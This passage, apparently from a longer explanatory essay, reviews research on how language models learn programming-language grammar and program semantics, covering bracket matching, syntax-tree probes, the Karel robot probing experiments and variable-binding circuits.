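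Even the models that learned a rule had trouble applying it repeatedly. When trained on paths of two actions, Detkov and Thomson's models recovered 95% of the missing transitions that followed directly from the training data, but only 49% of those that required working out another missing transition first. Training on paths of four actions raised the 49% to 95%, but accuracy on the longest chains of inference levelled off at about 20%.

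## How much of a programming language's grammar do models learn?

Code is easier to predict than English, even for a model that knows no grammar. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) argued in *On the Naturalness of Software* that most code, like most ordinary language, is simple and repetitive. They tested this with n-gram models, which predict the next token by counting how often each token has followed the last few. In Java, for example, `<` often follows the tokens `0 ; i`, because many loops begin with `for (int i = 0; i < n`. These models predicted code better than English. A low loss on code is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the language's grammar.

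### Keeping count

In 2015 Andrej Karpathy found some early evidence that networks learn more than short sequences. He trained recurrent networks to predict the source code of the Linux kernel one character at a time, and a few of the numbers in the hidden state followed recognisable features of the text. One was active inside comments and quotation marks, and another changed with the depth of nesting. A similar network trained on prose had a number that tracked the position in the line. Karpathy found these by eye, and most of the other numbers had no obvious meaning.

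In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) worked out how a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, keeps track of its position in a line. They had it predict the line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to encode each token's length and add up the lengths since the last break. They found that the hidden state represents the total as a position along a curve in a few dimensions, with different features active for different ranges of the count. Attention heads then transform this curve to estimate how much room is left on the line.

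The researchers checked this account with interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the count. Claude 3.5 Haiku has been through post-training, so the study doesn't show that next-token prediction alone produced the mechanism. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal follow-up, reports that model size alone does not determine how well open models predict line breaks.

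### What brackets require

A character count is a single number, but nested brackets require a model to remember an ordered list. The rules for two kinds of bracket fit in three lines:

```
S → ( S ) S
S → [ S ] S
S → nothing
```

This is a context-free grammar. S is a hidden symbol that never appears in the finished text, and each rule gives something that can replace it. Starting from S and applying rules until no S is left produces a correctly nested string. The record of which rule was used to replace each S is the string's syntax tree. Programming languages use the same kind of rules for expressions, statements and functions.

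The table shows what a model has to remember to predict the next closing bracket.

| Text so far | Brackets still open | Next closing bracket |
|---|---|---|
| `f(` | `(` | `)` |
| `f([` | `( [` | `]` |
| `f([g(` | `( [ (` | `)` |
| `f([g(x)` | `( [` | `]` |
| `f([g(x)]` | `(` | `)` |

If a language had only one kind of bracket, a model could close them correctly by counting how many are open. With two kinds, ten open brackets can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, each of which needs a different sequence of closing brackets. An n-gram model fails when the matching opening bracket lies outside its window. A transformer can look back to that bracket, but it still has to work out which earlier brackets have already been closed.

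*Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) tests recurrent networks on bracket completion because nested structure in ordinary language often goes along with simple word statistics, so it is hard to tell which of the two a network has learned. Brackets are also a fundamental case, since a classic theorem shows that every context-free language can be built from nested brackets by simpler operations.

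No fixed amount of memory is enough to match brackets nested to unlimited depth. But people seldom nest brackets very deeply, so a model could learn separate patterns for one, two and three levels and predict nearly all the brackets in published code. We therefore can't tell from good predictions on ordinary code whether a model has learned these separate patterns or a general method.

### Learning a harder grammar than Python's

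In Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial languages that are much harder to parse than brackets. Each grammar has seven levels and replaces every symbol with two or three symbols from the level below until only tokens remain, producing strings of up to 729 tokens. The hardest grammar has only three distinct tokens, and three symbols at each level between the tokens and the top.

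With so few tokens, the same short sequence can come from many different rules. One grammar includes these four, with letters replacing the original numbers for the hidden symbols:

```
P → 2 2 1        Q → 1 2        Q → 3 3 1        R → 3 3
```

A string that starts with 3 3 1 2 could begin with an R followed by a Q (3 3, then 1 2), or a Q followed by the beginning of a P (3 3 1, then 2). Only later tokens can determine which. In code, by contrast, a parser can match the two brackets in `()` as soon as it reaches them.

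The standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves short stretches of text and combines them into longer ones. Let DP(i, j, a) be 1 if symbol a can produce the tokens from i + 1 to j. For rules with two symbols on the right,

```
DP(k, j, a) = 1   if there is a rule a → b c and a position i with
                  DP(k, i, b) = 1  and  DP(i, j, c) = 1
```

In the example, DP(0, 2, R) and DP(2, 4, Q) are both 1. If the grammar had a rule T → R Q, DP(0, 4, T) would also be 1.

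Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 4.9 billion tokens of new strings, without giving them any information about the hidden symbols. Given the first 50 tokens of an unfamiliar string, the models could usually continue it to a valid ending. On the hardest grammar, models in which attention depends on the distance between tokens diverged from the true probabilities by less than 0.001 bits per token. The divergence was around ten times as high for the original GPT-2 design, which encodes each token's absolute position. The hardest grammar allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings, so memorising them can't explain these results.

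The researchers then trained linear probes to identify which hidden symbol each token came from at every level of the tree. This table gives the probes' accuracy on the hardest grammar.

| Model | Just above the tokens | Next level | Next level | Next level | Just below the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original design | 100% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-2, relative positions (rotary) | 100% | 97.7% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
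| DeBERTa, trained to fill in masked tokens | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Untrained network | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

These probes combined hidden states from the whole string, including tokens after the one in question. A stricter version used only the hidden state at the last token that a symbol produced, or at its immediate neighbours. This was enough to identify the symbol accurately in the models trained on next-token prediction, but not in DeBERTa for the higher levels. Allen-Zhu and Li think this is because a model can often fill in a masked token by matching patterns in the 20 or so tokens around it, so its training does less to teach it to parse the whole string.

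The location of this information matters for dynamic programming. To combine b and c into a, the model needs the result for b when it reaches the token where c ends. That result is available at the token where b ends, so attention would have to connect the two positions, and it does. Most of the variation in attention depended only on distance, but after the researchers subtracted the average for each distance, the strongest remaining links ran from the end of one symbol's tokens to the nearest end of another's.

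This evidence comes from probes and attention patterns rather than interventions, so it doesn't establish that the models use exactly these steps. But a model can't reliably finish new strings in these languages without solving the parsing problem in some way. The results also suggest that transformers can probably learn Python's grammar, which Allen-Zhu and Li note can be parsed from left to right without ambiguity. They found that a model with about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from English sentences.

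Allen-Zhu and Li gave every rule for a symbol the same probability and left out very rare rules, because learning those takes larger networks and longer training. Published code is harder to learn from, because programming languages have many constructions that programmers hardly ever use. A model may therefore learn the common parts of a grammar perfectly and still be unreliable on the rest.

Mistakes in the training text also affect what a model learns. When the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at the start of a string with random ones, models trained on perfect strings produced a valid continuation only about 30% of the time. Including errors in 10% of the training strings raised this to 60–82%, depending on the kind of error, when the researchers chose mostly the likeliest tokens. When they sampled from the model's full probabilities instead, it continued faulty beginnings with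 more errors and correct beginnings mostly correctly. Karvonen's chess models may have done something similar when they played weak moves after random ones.

### Reading a whole syntax tree

For real programming languages, the most direct attempt to recover a full syntax tree from hidden states is by Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*. A probe outputs numbers, so they first had to turn trees into numbers. Take the expression `a * b + c`, in which `a * b` forms a unit. The method first rewrites the tree so that every branching point has two branches, then records how far up the tree one has to go to connect each pair of neighbouring tokens:

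```
a       *       b       +       c
    2       1       3       1
```

Splitting the expression at the largest number separates `a * b` from `+ c`. Splitting each part in the same way recovers the rest of the nesting, so the probe only has to rank the numbers correctly. Two other sets of predictions give the names of the nodes, such as "assignment" or "block".

The probe projects each token's hidden state, a list of 768 numbers, onto a smaller space. It uses the distance between two neighbouring tokens in that space to predict the number between them. The probe worked best when the space had 64 to 128 dimensions, and the model's middle layers contained the most information about the syntax tree.

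The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted nodes that are right with the share of true nodes that the probe finds. A node counts as right only if its name and its first and last tokens are all correct.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
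| RoBERTa (trained on English) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeBERT's token vectors, before any layer | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The large gap between the trained models and the two controls shows that the probe could not parse the code by itself. With a score of 0.75, the probe recovers most of the tree but still gets many nodes wrong or misses them, while an ordinary parser gets every node right.

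RoBERTa's score is harder to interpret. RoBERTa was trained on books and English Wikipedia, yet the probe recovered better Python trees from its hidden states than from those of CodeBERTa, which was trained on code. Some patterns learned from English, such as matching punctuation, may transfer to code, and the probe could have learned the rest from the 20,000 programs it was trained on. A model can therefore get most of a high score on this test without knowing a programming language.

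CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeBERTa and RoBERTa learned by filling in masked tokens, and CodeT5 learned by reconstructing missing stretches of text, so none of them learned only by predicting the next token. They could use the text on both sides of a token. When such a model processes an opening bracket, it can already attend to the closing one, whereas a next-token model has to keep track of the open bracket until it predicts where to close it. The AST-Probe results therefore don't directly show what models learn from next-token prediction. Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison suggests that the difference in training can matter, at least for deep nesting.

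### Are some relations missing?

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They studied code models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, including several of the same ones, and argued that previous research had overestimated the models. Earlier studies of attention had ignored weights below 0.3, which discards more than 99.5% of them, and had focused on the heads whose remaining links most often matched the syntax tree. Many of those heads just attend to the next token, which is usually related to the current one anyway.

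With a threshold of 0.05, the best head in each layer covered at most about 40% of the relations in the syntax tree. These heads mainly missed relations between keywords or operators and the names that programmers choose. In one program, for example, the keyword `if` attended to `is` in its condition but not to the variable `ignore`.

Anand and colleagues also examined hidden states by checking whether they formed separate clusters. In one test, they tried to predict the distance in the syntax tree between a keyword and a name. This distance is 2 between `if` and `var1` in `if var1:`, but 3 in `if var1 == var2:`. For CodeGen, the model in the study most like an ordinary next-token predictor, accuracy on the five possible distances ranged from 54% to 68%. The researchers concluded that models fail to distinguish common syntactic structures and suggested that this could be a fundamental limitation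 of transformers.

Their criticism of the threshold is convincing, but their general conclusion goes too far. A keyword doesn't need to attend directly to a name, because information can pass through another token in an earlier layer. Poor accuracy on tree distances also doesn't mean the relation is absent. CodeGen's hidden states could be used to predict, with about 80% accuracy, whether a keyword and a name belonged to the same small part of the tree. The researchers may have looked for a description that the model doesn't use, as happened with the first linear probes of Othello-GPT. Transformers also learned Allen-Zhu and Li's more difficult grammars well, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion of a fundamental limitation.

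Anand and colleagues also claim that models encode these relations nonlinearly, so that simple probes would miss them. Their evidence is that they found more clusters than categories. But for the keyword-to-name distances, four of the eight models in their results formed exactly five clusters for the five categories, which indicates a linear encoding by their criterion.

### Why models misplace brackets

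Writing code tests grammar more directly, because a single missing bracket stops a program from running. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could close the brackets in an unfinished line of code. Each prompt was a comment such as `#print the string 691` followed by a line such as `print(str(691`. All the models have a separate token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so they could complete each line by choosing the right one of four tokens.

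| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

A model that applied one general rule for closing brackets shouldn't fall from 100% to 1% accuracy when the line needs one more closing bracket. To find out what the models do instead, Rai and colleagues converted the output of each attention head and many feed-forward neurons into scores for the four closing-bracket tokens. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 scored the right token highest at least 70% of the time for only one of the four bracket counts, six did so for two, and only one did so for all four. That head was right almost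 every time, while the whole model averaged 96%, and it attended mainly to a function name whose bracket was still open.

The neurons were even more specialised, partly because each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. One neuron in CodeLlama has `)` near the bottom of its pattern and both `)))` and `))))` near the top. When the prompt needs one bracket, the multiplier is negative on average, which reverses the pattern and promotes `)`. When the prompt needs four, the multiplier is positive, which promotes `))))` but also the wrong answer `)))`.

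The final scores are roughly the sum of all these contributions, so unreliable heads can outweigh a reliable one. Suppose a reliable head favours `))))` over `)))` by 2 points, and three unreliable heads each favour `)))` by 1 point. The model chooses `)))`, which leads by 1 point. If we double the reliable head's output, `))))` leads by 1 point instead.

Rai and colleagues did essentially this. They ranked the heads by how reliably they promoted the right token, then multiplied the output of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. With ten heads adjusted, GPT-2 XL went from 0% to about 100% accuracy on both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads adjusted, every model reached about 100% on every version of the task, except that GPT-2 Small fell short on four brackets. The models already had what they needed to answer correctly, and these heads can control the output. In Pythia, strengthening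 either of two separate sets of four heads was enough, so the model contains more than one working method.

This resembles the evidence that Othello-GPT combines many local rules. Training may leave the unreliable heads in place because they help in common cases. A head that works only for one closing bracket often lowers the loss, and the four-bracket prompts it gets wrong are rare in published code.

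Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, describe a related competition during training. A small transformer trained on artificial code first focused its attention on frequent tokens such as `=` and `;`, and its accuracy rose when its attention shifted to the variables. However, they use "syntax" to mean these frequent separators, so their experiment provides little evidence about how models learn nested structure.

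Rai and colleagues' prompts were also artificial, since people rarely convert a number to a string three times in a row. The only difference between the test prompts and those used to choose the heads was the number being converted. On more realistic programming problems, strengthening 20 heads raised the share solved from 11.6% to 17.1% for Llama 2, but changed it by less than one percentage point for CodeLlama and Pythia. The study explains how a model can make bracket errors despite having a reliable method, but its models date from 2019 to 2023, so it doesn't show how often current models make such errors.

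## Can a model learn what programs do from text alone?

The grammar of a programming language concerns only the text of its programs, so a model can plausibly learn it from text. What a program does is harder to learn this way, because source code lists instructions and usually leaves out their effects. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on text has no way to learn what the text means, whether it is written in Java or in English. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

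### All the Java on GitHub

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. For English, that something is what speakers intend to communicate. For Java, it is the function from a program's inputs to its outputs.

Bender and Koller ask us to imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model receives no compiler, no compiled code and no sample inputs or outputs. It can have any design, and we can train it for as long as we like. We then give it a program and ask what the program outputs. Bender and Koller admit that this test is "patently unfair". They use it to argue that the training data lack the information the test requires, and that more data of the same kind would not supply it.

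Their argument is correct for a corpus that contains no evidence of what programs do. Suppose a corpus consists of random sequences of the commands `turnLeft`, `turnRight` and `move`. If we swapped the meanings of the two turns, every text would be equally likely, so no learner could work out from the corpus which command turns left.

But people don't write code at random. They check that a number isn't zero before dividing by it, and they stop a loop before it runs past the end of a list. These habits depend on what division and lists do, so even code without any outputs contains some evidence about semantics. Real repositories also contain much more direct evidence:

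```
assert add(2, 3) == 5             a unit test

>>> 7 // 2                        an interactive session
3

attempt 3 of 3 failed, exiting    a log
```

Bender and Koller discuss unit tests, which check whether a piece of code gives the expected result, because colleagues had raised them as an objection. They concede that a learner could conceivably learn what Java means from such tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

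It is unclear why a next-token predictor would need to be told what a test is, since working out the answer after `assert add(2, 3) ==` lowers its loss either way. The more serious difficulty is that tokens that depend on the result of running code, such as the output of `len("hello")`, are rare.

### How much can assertions teach?

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) turned the disagreement about unit tests into a mathematical problem. Its learner can query an oracle to find out whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context (the text before and after them). It is as if programmers had written an assertion for every pair of expressions the learner might compare.

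The learner uses the oracle's answers to build a representation of each expression. A second procedure, which can't consult the oracle, receives two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions are equal in that context. To succeed, the system must be right for every pair of expressions in every context where both are valid. The learner has to finish its queries before it receives the context, since otherwise it could get the answer from the oracle.

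In simple arithmetic, an expression has the same value wherever it appears, so `2+6` is always 8. Merrill and colleagues call such languages strongly transparent and prove that assertions are enough to learn any of them in this sense. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and represents an expression by the position of the first string that the oracle marks as equal to it. The first match for both `2+2` and `3+1` is `4`, so they get the same representation, while the first match for `2+3` is `5`. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself.

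Variables break this condition. The value of `x + 6` is 8 after `x = 2` but 9 after `x = 3`. To show that assertions can then be insufficient, the researchers constructed a family of languages based on Python. Each has a built-in constant M, which can be any whole number or infinity, and the learner doesn't know which. The programs look like this, with a number in place of n:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
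print(leq())
```

The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that the second procedure can tell, for every n, whether they are equal. Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, 1,000 and 5,000, and the oracle answers "equal" each time. These answers are correct whether M is infinite or 5,001, but at n = 6,000 the two expressions are equal only if M is infinite. However many questions the learner asks, setting M just above the largest n it tried produces the same answers as an infinite M. So no learner can find representations that work for every language in the family.

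The proof is valid, but its assumptions limit what it implies about real code. It requires the learner to be right about every number, however large, and to choose among infinitely many languages. If the learner knows M, the problem disappears. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by binary search, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. A human programmer who couldn't look up M would also fail the original test.

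The theorem also doesn't imply that every language with variables is impossible to learn. Merrill and colleagues suggest that code such as `x = 3; assert x == 3` could help a system start to learn assignment. Their positive result is also hard to apply to real code, because it relies on an oracle that answers every question, whereas programmers write relatively few assertions and nearly all of them are meant to pass.

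### A robot whose steps never appear in the text

Jin and Rinard tested what next-token prediction teaches when the text contains examples of what programs do. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch, so everything it learned came from their data. The programs control a robot on an 8 × 8 grid, using a reduced version of the teaching language Karel with five commands:

- `move` takes the robot one square forward, unless an obstacle is in the way.
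- `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it by 90 degrees.
- `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add a marker to its square or remove one.

The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. They ran each program on five random grids, then wrote out the starting and final grids, followed by the program. The text never includes the intermediate grids.

Here is a slightly shorter example on part of a grid, where `^` is the robot facing north, `#` is an obstacle and `1` is a marker. The program is `turnRight move putMarker turnLeft move`.

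```
start            end

.  .  .  .       .  .  ^  .
.  ^  .  #       .  .  1  #
```

The table shows a hand trace of the program. Each position is the number of squares east and north of the start, and there are no other obstacles nearby.

| Command | Position | Facing | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 0) | north | no |
| `turnRight` | (0, 0) | east | no |
| `move` | (1, 0) | east | yes |
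| `putMarker` | (1, 0) | east | yes |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0) | north | no |
| `move` | (1, 1) | north | no |

The training text would show only the first and last situations, but a model that tracks the robot in between can better predict the commands. For example, if it represents the robot as facing north, one square south of its final position, it can predict that the last command is `move`.

A single example of a program's start and end states doesn't determine the states in between. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), a follow-up study, describes an alternative language in which `putMarker` makes the robot jump to a random square, and `turnRight` returns it, puts down the marker and turns it right. A program that uses the two commands in that order could end in the same state in both languages. Such alternatives no longer fit the examples across many random programs, which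 use the commands in every order.

This experiment is closer to the case Bender and Koller conceded than to their Java thought experiment, because it includes the sample inputs and outputs that the thought experiment excluded. It does test their further claim that a developer would have to equip the learner to interpret such examples, since nobody did so here. But every program came with five complete examples in a fixed format, which is far more help than ordinary code provides.

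### From babbling to correct programs

The researchers tested the model on 10,000 new sets of grids made with programs of one to ten commands. The model wrote a program for each set, choosing the command with the highest predicted probability at each step. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs were correct.

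| Part of training | Programs the model wrote | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| First half | Highly repetitive | About 10% |
| Third quarter | Much more varied | Rose from 10% to 25% |
| Last quarter | About as varied as before | Rose from 25% to over 90% |

Jin and Rinard call these phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. About a fifth of the way through training, for example, the model answered every test with nine `pickMarker` commands. "Syntax" is a loose name for what it learned in the second phase, because it couldn't make a grammatical mistake. The researchers let it write only the five commands, and any sequence of them is a valid program.

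As the model improved, its programs also became shorter on average than the random programs used to make the grids. A random program may turn the robot left and then right again, and leaving out both commands gives the same result. *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, a 2023 version of the study, presents the shorter programs as evidence that a model's output can differ from its training text in a way that reflects meaning. The programs were shorter partly because the model always chose the most likely command.

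### Reading the robot's state

Just before the model wrote each command, Jin and Rinard saved its hidden state, averaged over all the layers. They then trained probes to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it was facing and whether an obstacle was ahead. The scores below are geometric means of the accuracies for these three features, so a score of 80% does not mean the probe got all three right 80% of the time. The "current" state is the one that results from the command the model is about to write.

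| | Current state | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Baseline | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The baseline is given the true current state and predicts that it will stay the same. This is often a good prediction because some actions, such as putting down a marker, change none of the three features. The baseline beats every probe at predicting one step ahead but narrowly loses to the largest probe at two steps.

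The researchers interpret the results for later states as evidence that the model represents what it intends to write. The probe's small lead over the baseline two steps ahead is weak evidence for this, even though the baseline has the advantage of knowing the current state exactly. The model's input also includes the final grids, which show the robot's destination and so hint at where it will be in two steps. A probe could use that information even if the model had not planned any particular commands.

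The evidence against simple memorisation is better. Every training program has at least six commands, so the text never shows the result of running only the first five or fewer. Yet the largest probe identified the robot's direction after one to five commands 87% to 89% of the time, at least as well as after six to eight. Its accuracy for position fell from 93% after one command to 75% after five. The 93% figure is less impressive than it looks, because after one command the robot can be at most one square from its start.

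In the second half of training, probe accuracy also rose with the share of correct programs, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.90. This correlation alone is weak evidence of a connection, since many things improve as a model trains.

### Does the model interpret the program, or does the probe?

The probes might have learned to execute a list of commands stored in the hidden states, even if the model had learned nothing about what the commands do.

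As a control, Jin and Rinard trained new probes on the same hidden states after changing what the commands do. One version only swaps the two turns. In the other, which they call adversarial, `turnRight` moves the robot, `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right, and `move` and `putMarker` turn it left. The example program then runs as follows:

| Command | With the turns swapped | In the adversarial version |
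|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | (0, 0), facing west | (0, 1), facing north |
| `move` | (−1, 0), facing west | (0, 1), facing west |
| `putMarker` | (−1, 0), facing west | (0, 1), facing south |
| `turnLeft` | (−1, 0), facing north | (0, 1), facing west |
| `move` | (−1, 1), facing north | (0, 1), facing south |

A drop in accuracy counts against the idea that the hidden states contain only a list of commands. The table shows the drops for the current state.

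| Probe | Original score | Drop with turns swapped | Drop in adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 5.9 points | 10.1 points |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 2.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 1.7 points | 6.2 points |

All six drops are in the direction the researchers predicted. The control also corrected a misleading result from early in training, when probes sometimes scored well because the model wrote only a few different programs. At that stage, probes did equally well with the turns swapped, which suggests that the probes themselves had learned the meanings of those few programs.

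Jin and Rinard checked whether each drop grew as the model wrote correct programs more often during the second half of training. The relationship was statistically significant for five of the six drops, but not for the 6.2-point drop (p = 0.169). The tests use snapshots from a single training run, so they don't show how much the drops would vary if the researchers trained the model again.

Some of the drops are also small. In the adversarial version, the largest probe's score fell from 82.3% to 76.1% on a language the model was not trained on. Most of the 82.3% could therefore reflect what a probe of that size can learn on its own.

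### Making the comparison fairer

Each altered language has a weakness as a control. Swapping the turns usually just reflects the robot's path, as it does in the example. A probe can easily convert the original state into its mirror image, so we should expect only a small drop even if the model tracks the robot perfectly. In the adversarial version, four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two in the original. This may make the robot's direction harder to work out from a list of commands, which may account for some of the drop.

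The final grids are another problem because they come from running programs with the original meanings, so they help a probe predict the original states more than the altered ones. In a further test, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and made the model process the random programs instead of writing its own. The drops for swapped turns almost disappeared (0.1 to 0.4 points for the current state), but the adversarial drops remained large (7.0, 12.2 and 12.5 points).

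In *Latent Causal Probing*, the two researchers acknowledge that their earlier controls did not meet the conditions for a valid comparison, and they state what those conditions are. Let M be the original language and M′ the altered one, and let acc(A, B) be the accuracy of a probe that reads states of language B from a model trained on language A. The model's own contribution is

```
acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)
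```

This compares how well a probe can read the original states from the original model and from one trained on the altered language. Measuring it directly would require training a second language model. Jin and Rinard instead measure

```
acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)
```

which requires only a new probe. If acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), the second difference can't be larger than the first, so a positive result means that the model contributed something. They add a second condition, that a probe should do at least as well when both it and the model use M′ as when both use M. This guarantees the same conclusion with the two languages exchanged.

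They then chose a fairer alteration, in which `turnRight` turns the robot left, `turnLeft` moves it and `move` turns it right. Two commands still turn the robot and one still moves it, so the two languages are equally complicated. They also removed the final grids from the text given to the model during probing.

| States | Probe | Accuracy | Drop with altered meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At program lengths that occur in training | One hidden layer | About 48% | About 12 points |
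| | Two hidden layers | About 51% | About 15 points |
| At shorter or longer lengths | One hidden layer | About 52% | About 4 points |
| | Two hidden layers | About 58% | About 7 points |

Linear probes also showed drops. Swapping only `move` and `turnLeft` gave almost the same results. When the researchers swapped only the two turns, the differences were noise around zero, which they attribute to the mirror-image problem.

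Compared with the original control, this is stronger evidence that the hidden states contain information about the commands' meanings. Accuracy was higher for the unfamiliar lengths but the drops were smaller, so a probe's raw accuracy can be a poor guide to what the model contributes. The positive drops at those lengths suggest that the model learned something about the commands beyond the final grids it was trained on.

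### Does the model use what it represents?

Neither study changed the model's hidden states to see whether it would write a different program, the way researchers changed Othello-GPT's representation of the board. The results therefore show that information about what programs do can be read from the hidden states, but not whether the model uses it. In MIT News' 2024 article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard called it an open question whether the model uses its representation to solve the task. He said the results were consistent with this, but added that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question".

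Researchers could in principle edit part of the model's hidden state so that it represents the robot as facing east instead of north, then check whether the model adds the turn needed to reach the same final grid. If the model continued with the same commands, that would be weak evidence that its representation of direction is a by-product of some other method.

No independent group appears to have published a replication. The closest recent work, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), studies much larger systems. It reports that linear probes can read four difficult properties of programs from the hidden states of coding agents, which are models that edit code and run tests. The paper suggests that both next-token prediction and post-training contribute to these representations, so it can't show what a model would learn from text alone.

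The Karel programs are also much simpler than ordinary code. The researchers removed Karel's loops and conditionals, so each command runs exactly once. The nearest thing to a branch is `move`, which does nothing if an obstacle is in the way. The language also has no variables, so the model never has to track which value belongs to which name. Jin acknowledged in the MIT News article that the language was very simple and the model relatively small.

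## What do models keep track of when they read code?

Unlike the robot programs, ordinary code has variables, and a model often has to look up a variable's value before it can predict what comes next. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied this skill in isolation. Each of their programs has 16 lines of assignments, such as `b = 8` or `q = b`, and a final line with a query such as `#z:`, which the model should complete with the value of `z`. To find that value, the model has to follow a chain of one to four assignments, while other chains in the same program lead to other digits.

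### Learning to follow a chain

The researchers trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch on 450,000 of these programs. For the first 800 training steps, the model learned little more than that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the model had started to answer with the digit on the first line or, less often, the second. The first line always assigns a digit, since there is no earlier variable to refer to, and long chains often start there. Much later, accuracy jumped to 99%, and it ended above 99.9%. Training runs from six random starting points all went through the same phases.

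The paper describes the training as standard next-token prediction on the program and its answer together, so the loss covered every token, not just the answer. The answer is only one token in about 68, and many of the others are random letters and digits that no model could predict well. This may help explain why the full method took so long to appear. Training on the other tokens may still have favored the method a little. The researchers made longer chains more likely to grow, so a model that tracks the chains can better predict which variable follows an equals sign.

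### Where the value goes

One of their examples contains the chain `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`, with unrelated assignments in between. To trace the 8 through the network, Wu and colleagues patched in hidden states from a run with a different digit, one token and layer at a time, and checked whether the model's score for the new digit rose. The value took this route:

```
b = 8      starts at the 8
q = b      moves to this b
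z = q      moves to this q
#z:        moves to this z, then to the colon, where the model answers
```

They also patched the outputs of single attention heads to find which ones move the value. The data below combine results from many programs in which the answer is not on the first two lines. "6.5" means head 5 in layer 6.

| Part of the route | Main attention heads |
|---|---|
| First step along the chain | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
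| Second and third steps | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| To the colon | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 helps with the second and third steps, so the model seems to reuse an operation along the chain. The Othello neuron that applied its rule in only one column of the board was much less general.

To get the right value for `b` in `q = b`, the model has to use attention to find the line that assigned `b`. The researchers found two small parts of the hidden state at the token after each equals sign, one encoding the digit and the other encoding the variable name on the left of the line. Swapping only the digit part between programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. The state at the `8` in `b = 8` therefore works somewhat like a labelled box, with `b` as the label and 8 as the contents.

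The early shortcut never disappeared. When the answer is on the first line and the chain has more than one step, the first layers mostly move the digit straight to the final colon. This causes errors on programs of unfamiliar length. The model remained accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines if the answer was on the second line or later. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The bracket errors had a similar cause.

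The model also handled chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not on the first two lines, although it had trained on chains of at most four. A 12-layer model can't do this by taking one step per layer, so it must sometimes cover several steps at once or use other clues, such as how few wrong digits would be left to choose from when a 13-step chain fills most of a 16-line program. Patching also failed to trace the value all the way through four-step chains, so the account is least complete for the longest chains.

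### Why a probe missed the variables

Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the entire program state at the end of each line. The best probe got all the variables right only 8.9% of the time and identified the values of assigned variables 31% of the time. If they had used only probes, they might have concluded that the model doesn't track variables at all.

The probes tested for a complete table of variables in one place. A transformer doesn't need such a table, because attention can return to the line where a variable got its value. The interventions succeeded because they traced one value through the tokens where the model keeps it. So a model can handle variables correctly without representing the program state in the form used to define the language's semantics.

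### Predicting types after a change of names

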